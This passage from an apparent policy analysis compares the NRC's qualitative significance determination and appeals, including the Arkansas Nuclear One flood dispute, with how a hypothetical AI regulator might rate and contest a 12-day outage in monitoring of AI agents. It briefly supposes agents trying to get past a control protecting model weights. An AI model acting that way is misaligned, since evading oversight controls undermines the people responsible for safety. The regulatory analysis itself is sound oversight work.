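When no other tool suits a finding, staff can use the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*, which the agency introduced in 2006. By early 2018 they had used it to settle roughly 13 percent of findings above Green, according to the NRC's *Evaluation of the Clarity of Qualitative Factors in the Significance Determination Process*. Its use rose for a while, partly because of findings about flood protection, and then fell.

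Staff are not allowed to switch to this method because another tool gave a colour that seemed too high or too low. An AI regulator would need the same rule if it had both fixed criteria and a method based on judgement. Otherwise it could choose whichever gave the grade it wanted.

The staff start with a rough evaluation based on cautious assumptions to see whether they can exclude any colours. They then consider seven attributes, and managers weigh the results together. The table applies the attributes to the invented lapse.

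| Attribute | The regulator's point | The company's point |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth (other layers of protection) | Nothing else could detect unexpected behaviour | The agents still could not reach the weights |
| Safety margin | The safety policy allowed for no interruption | The agents were much less capable than those the policy was written for |
| Extent of the problem | The same settings file controls other monitors | Only one monitor went off |
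| How badly the safeguard failed | It was off completely | Logging continued for ten days |
| Exposure time | 12 days | 12 days |
| Recovery actions | Staff could not respond to alerts that never came | Staff read the logs afterwards |
| Anything else relevant | The company had promised the public continuous monitoring | The company found and reported the error itself |

The two sides agree on only one of the seven rows, and no formula turns the rows into a grade. Two competent panels could write identical tables, and one could still choose "moderate" and the other "serious".

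NRC staff once tried to develop a way of combining the attributes. The industry strongly opposed it, and the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote in October 2017 that the NRC should abandon its revision of the method. Some NRC staff also thought the work was a poor use of resources. The agency settled for defining the attributes more clearly, so managers still make the last step by judgement. The NRC asks them to consider whether other decision makers would have raised the same extra factors. This check is useful but covers only the last row.

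### The Arkansas flood dispute

An instructive dispute over one of these ratings concerned Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant run by Entergy. Barriers meant to keep floodwater away from safety equipment had unsealed openings, and most of the defects dated from construction. The NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2015) gives the agency's final decision and much of Entergy's case.

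After a preliminary Yellow rating, Entergy calculated that the yearly chance of core damage had risen by about 0.8 in a million for Unit 1, which is Green, and 1.36 in a million for Unit 2, which is White. These results depended heavily on how often water would rise above ground level at the site. Entergy's own best and cautious estimates of this differed by a factor of about 12.5, at about once in 870,000 years and once in 69,000 years.

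NRC staff replied that existing methods were credible only for floods that happen about once in 10,000 years or more often, and that estimates for rarer floods could be wrong by "several orders of magnitude". They agreed that a frequency above once in 10,000 years would be too pessimistic, but did not accept that anyone could show the frequency was below once in 100,000 years. They therefore rated the finding by judgement, with calculations as a guide.

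Entergy also said that its operators could have kept the reactors cool during a flood. NRC inspectors checked this claim after the conference. One plan relied on pumping water through an idle system at 76 pounds per square inch, but the inspectors found that the pressure might be only about 55, which was too low. Another plan was to move a portable pump into place, which Entergy had timed at one hour on dry ground. The access road is a foot lower than the plant, and the inspectors thought the job could take more than seven hours in a flood. Entergy had estimated a 5 percent chance that both plans would fail. The NRC estimated that the portable pump plan by itself had a 37 percent chance of failing for Unit 1 and an 85 percent chance for Unit 2.

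For Unit 2, the risk from burst pipes inside the plant was enough to make the finding Yellow. For Unit 1, the NRC's calculation gave White, even with optimistic assumptions about the operators. The agency still rated the finding Yellow, mainly because of the uncertainty about floods and because Entergy had no long-term way to restore two safety functions. In March 2015 both units moved to Column 4, since each already had another Yellow finding. If the NRC had followed its calculation, Unit 1 would probably have been in Column 3.

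The decision on Unit 1 is hard to reconcile with the NRC's current basis document, under which staff should not lean towards caution merely because they are uncertain, when the error could be in either direction. Entergy might have had an arguable appeal on that point if the same guidance applied in 2015. But the staff had explained at length why they did not trust the low flood figures, and the missing long-term measures were a separate reason for concern.

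The Arkansas case supports the prediction that companies would find these ratings hard to overturn. Entergy brought several methods of estimating floods and five plans for coping with them, and the NRC changed neither colour. However, the NRC won much of the argument with facts its inspectors could check, such as water pressure and the height of a road. An AI regulator would need staff who could check comparable facts. In the invented case, they would have to test whether the control protecting the weights would have stopped an agent trying to get past it.

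### The three grounds for appeal

If the invented regulator copied the NRC's three grounds for appeal, the first would cover much more than it does for reactors.

The NRC can refuse to hear appeals about modelling assumptions because its staff have a model they can document. In the pump example, the analyst writes down an exposure of 92 days, explains the halving rule and shows how the colour changes under other assumptions. The company may dislike the figure, but it can see how the analyst reached it, and an official can confirm that the explanation exists.

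The AI rating has no modelling assumptions, so the bar on disputing them does not exclude any objections. Almost every objection becomes a claim that the rating "lacked justification". Suppose the final letter says that the lapse was serious because monitoring is an essential safeguard. The company can answer that, by this reasoning, a ten-minute outage would be serious too. The regulator then has to explain how a 12-day lapse differs from a ten-minute one, and why the difference is enough for "serious" but not for "critical".

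The regulator could close this route with a single clause excluding disputes about "expert judgement", as the NRC excludes disputes about modelling. The company could then appeal over almost nothing, because the whole grade is expert judgement. Under the NRC's exclusion, a company can still argue that staff misread their own guidance or ignored facts about the plant. Any regulator that borrows the NRC's wording should therefore check how much of its own ratings the exclusion would cover.

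The company could use the other two grounds as a reactor owner would. If it had explained at the conference that the agents could not reach the weights, and the staff never considered this, it could appeal on that ground. If it had said that it was recovering the two missing days of logs from a backup, it could submit the logs later as new information.

The recovered logs might help less than the company hoped. A safety grade measures the danger that a lapse created, whether or not harm followed. The NRC would not lower the rating of a broken pump just because nobody needed the pump. Clean logs provide only limited evidence about how often the agents try something harmful. If the logs showed 30,000 tasks and no harmful act, the company could say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below about one in 10,000. At that rate, a company that ran a million tasks a year could still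 have up to 100 harmful acts a year. The estimate also assumes that staff would recognise a harmful act in the logs.

### Who has to prove what

Either of the first two predictions can be right, depending on who bears the burden of proof. When the risk estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100, the regulator cannot show that a "serious" rating is correct and the company cannot show that it is wrong, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose.

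NRC staff must justify any colour above Green, but they do not have to prove their assumptions. Once they have given reasons, the company has to show that the reasons fail. This favours the company if the regulator's letter is careless and the regulator otherwise, so the regulator has a reason to write a good letter. That is probably the most an appeal can achieve when nobody can measure the risk.

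### An independent reviewer, then a judge

If the company could appeal to a separate body that reconsidered everything, as the Nuclear Energy Institute wanted for reactors, the reviewer would have the same seven rows and no better evidence. It might well choose "moderate". Bank grades also depend heavily on judgement, and the ombudsman at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency changed 41 percent of the decisions it ruled on. But unless the reviewer had something to compare the case with, a changed rating would show only that two sets of experts disagreed.

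Earlier cases could provide that comparison. The NRC expects its staff's judgements to be consistent with similar previous ones, where appropriate. If the regulator had published 30 ratings, and had called a 20-day outage at another laboratory "moderate", the company would have a strong argument that did not depend on an estimate of risk. The first few companies to receive ratings would have no such cases to cite, and neither would later ones if the regulator kept its ratings confidential, as bank examiners do.

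Judicial review would come last, if at all, because a US court would probably not review a rating that led only to an inspection. If a court did review a rating, it would probably uphold one supported by a table like the one above and an honest statement of the regulator's uncertainty, but probably not one supported only by a sentence about the importance of monitoring.

### Disputes over outside tests

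In the hypothetical case, the company admits the facts. It would have other objections if the regulator relied on an outside firm's test.

Suppose the firm found the company's public chatbot giving dangerous advice. The company might reply that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of the chatbot's safeguards were switched off.

This objection is about the test conditions, and examining it doesn't require a risk model. Under the NRC's rules, a company could appeal if staff had ignored an actual configuration that it had pointed out. Here, the regulator could respond by repeating the test on the public version. It might also ask why the safeguards were off in an interface that other businesses use to build products, which could become a separate finding.

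An objection about severity would be harder to settle. Suppose a security firm broke into the company's network and told the regulator that the weakness was "critical". The company might reply that the firm had exaggerated the danger and broken the company's rules for outside researchers.

The two sides could probably use access logs to establish what the firm reached. They would still have no common scale of severity for judging whether the firm had exaggerated, so it could point to the speed of the break-in, and the company to what stayed out of reach. The dispute about the firm's conduct would have no bearing on severity, since a weakness is equally dangerous whoever finds it. A regulator would do well to separate severity from conduct before the conference, or the company could spend most of its time there on the firm's conduct.

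### The same lapse under a rule based on facts

Now suppose the regulator has no severity grades. It requires a company to record any interruption in monitoring, to report one that lasts more than a day, and to also accept an outside inspection if it lasts more than seven days. The 12-day lapse leads to the same inspection as the "serious" grade did.

| The company's argument | Under the grade | Under the rule |
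|---|---|---|
| The agents could not reach the weights | Central | Irrelevant |
| The surviving logs show no harm | Some weight | Irrelevant |
| The company found the error itself | Some weight | Irrelevant |
| The lapse was shorter than 12 days | Minor | Matters only if it lasted seven days or less |
| The monitoring was only partly off | Some weight | Depends on how the rule defines "off" |
| The rule does not cover this system | Available | Central |
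| Seven days is an arbitrary limit | Does not arise | Available, mainly when the regulator makes the rule |

Suppose the monitoring program kept running for the first three days but sent its alerts to a mailbox no one checked. The company could argue that monitoring was off for only nine days, but that wouldn't help, because nine days is still more than seven. Disputes like this are narrow, and records can usually settle them. Companies can win them, as Energy Northwest did when the NRC withdrew a lesser violation after the Columbia waste shipment.

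The regulator could choose the seven-day limit without a risk model. The NRC did something similar with its performance indicators, which count events such as unplanned shutdowns. Lochbaum explains that it set the line between Green and White so that 95 percent of reactors had historically been on the Green side, although it based the higher thresholds largely on risk. Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey crossed that line in 2016 with its fourth unplanned shutdown. An AI regulator could collect a year of reports on monitoring failures and set its limit so that 5 percent of them lasted longer. Exceeding the limit would show that a lapse was unusually long, which is a reasonable basis for an inspection, but not that it was dangerous.

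The rule ignores facts that matter to safety. It would treat an agent that sorts office files the same as one that can change the code used to train new models. A six-day failure on the company's most powerful system would not trigger an inspection. A company might also avoid inspection by restarting its monitoring for an hour every six days, unless the regulator counted the total time off. The regulator could set shorter limits for agents with more dangerous permissions. This would bring back some of the considerations behind a severity grade, but inspectors could check them against a list of permissions.

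Fixed rules also fail to cover cases that their writers did not foresee. California's definition of a reportable incident relies mostly on stated facts, and according to KQED it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Similarly, the NRC's flowcharts for public radiation safety had no branch for badly packed radioactive waste, so NRC staff rated such a finding by judgement while they wrote a new branch. The NRC reissued those flowcharts in August 2026. An AI regulator could likewise use judgement for the first case of a new kind and then turn the result into a rule.

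The NRC also uses both facts and judgement. In its guidance on emergency strategies for keeping fuel cool, the irrecoverable loss of any one strategy is Green. The loss of several strategies is White if water can no longer reach the reactor or the spent fuel pool. But the NRC keeps its list of examples short to discourage staff from applying it mechanically. This leaves staff free to deal with unusual cases, and lets companies argue that their case is unusual.

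### Choices that decide how contestable a rating is

The regulator must first decide what to rate. If it rates how dangerous the lapse was, the company can dispute nearly everything in the seven rows, but if it bases duties on how long the lapse lasted, the company can dispute little more than the dates and definitions. The regulator could also rate the company's performance, as the NRC does, and the company could then argue that a supplier caused the error. If the regulator rated the model itself, the configuration error would be almost irrelevant.

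Who hears the appeal matters more in a dispute over judgement than in one over fact. The office that issued the rating and an outside body would read a timestamp the same way, but officials who have already chosen "serious" over "moderate" have a reason to defend that choice. The case for an independent reviewer is therefore stronger in AI than in most disputes over a reactor's delta-CDF, but a reviewer who started without published criteria or past cases would only be substituting their own opinion for the regulator's.

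A regulator must also decide who may bring an appeal. If only the company can, every appeal will seek a lower grade. An employee in the invented case might know that the agents had tried to get past the control on the weights a month earlier, and might think the lapse was "critical". The regulator could let such a person submit evidence before the final rating and require its own staff to answer it. This would matter less under a rule based on facts, although an employee could still report that the monitoring had been off for longer than the company admitted.

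The regulator would still have to decide whether protective steps should wait for the appeal. The NRC continues its extra inspections during an appeal, which removes the incentive to stall that mine operators had around 2010. The AI regulator could order the inspection at once and hold back any fine until the appeal was over. If the company won, it would have gone through one unnecessary inspection. If the inspection instead had to wait for an appeal that took 105 days, the NRC's maximum, the company's controls would go unchecked for almost nine times as long as the original lapse. An order to stop training a model would need a much faster appeal.
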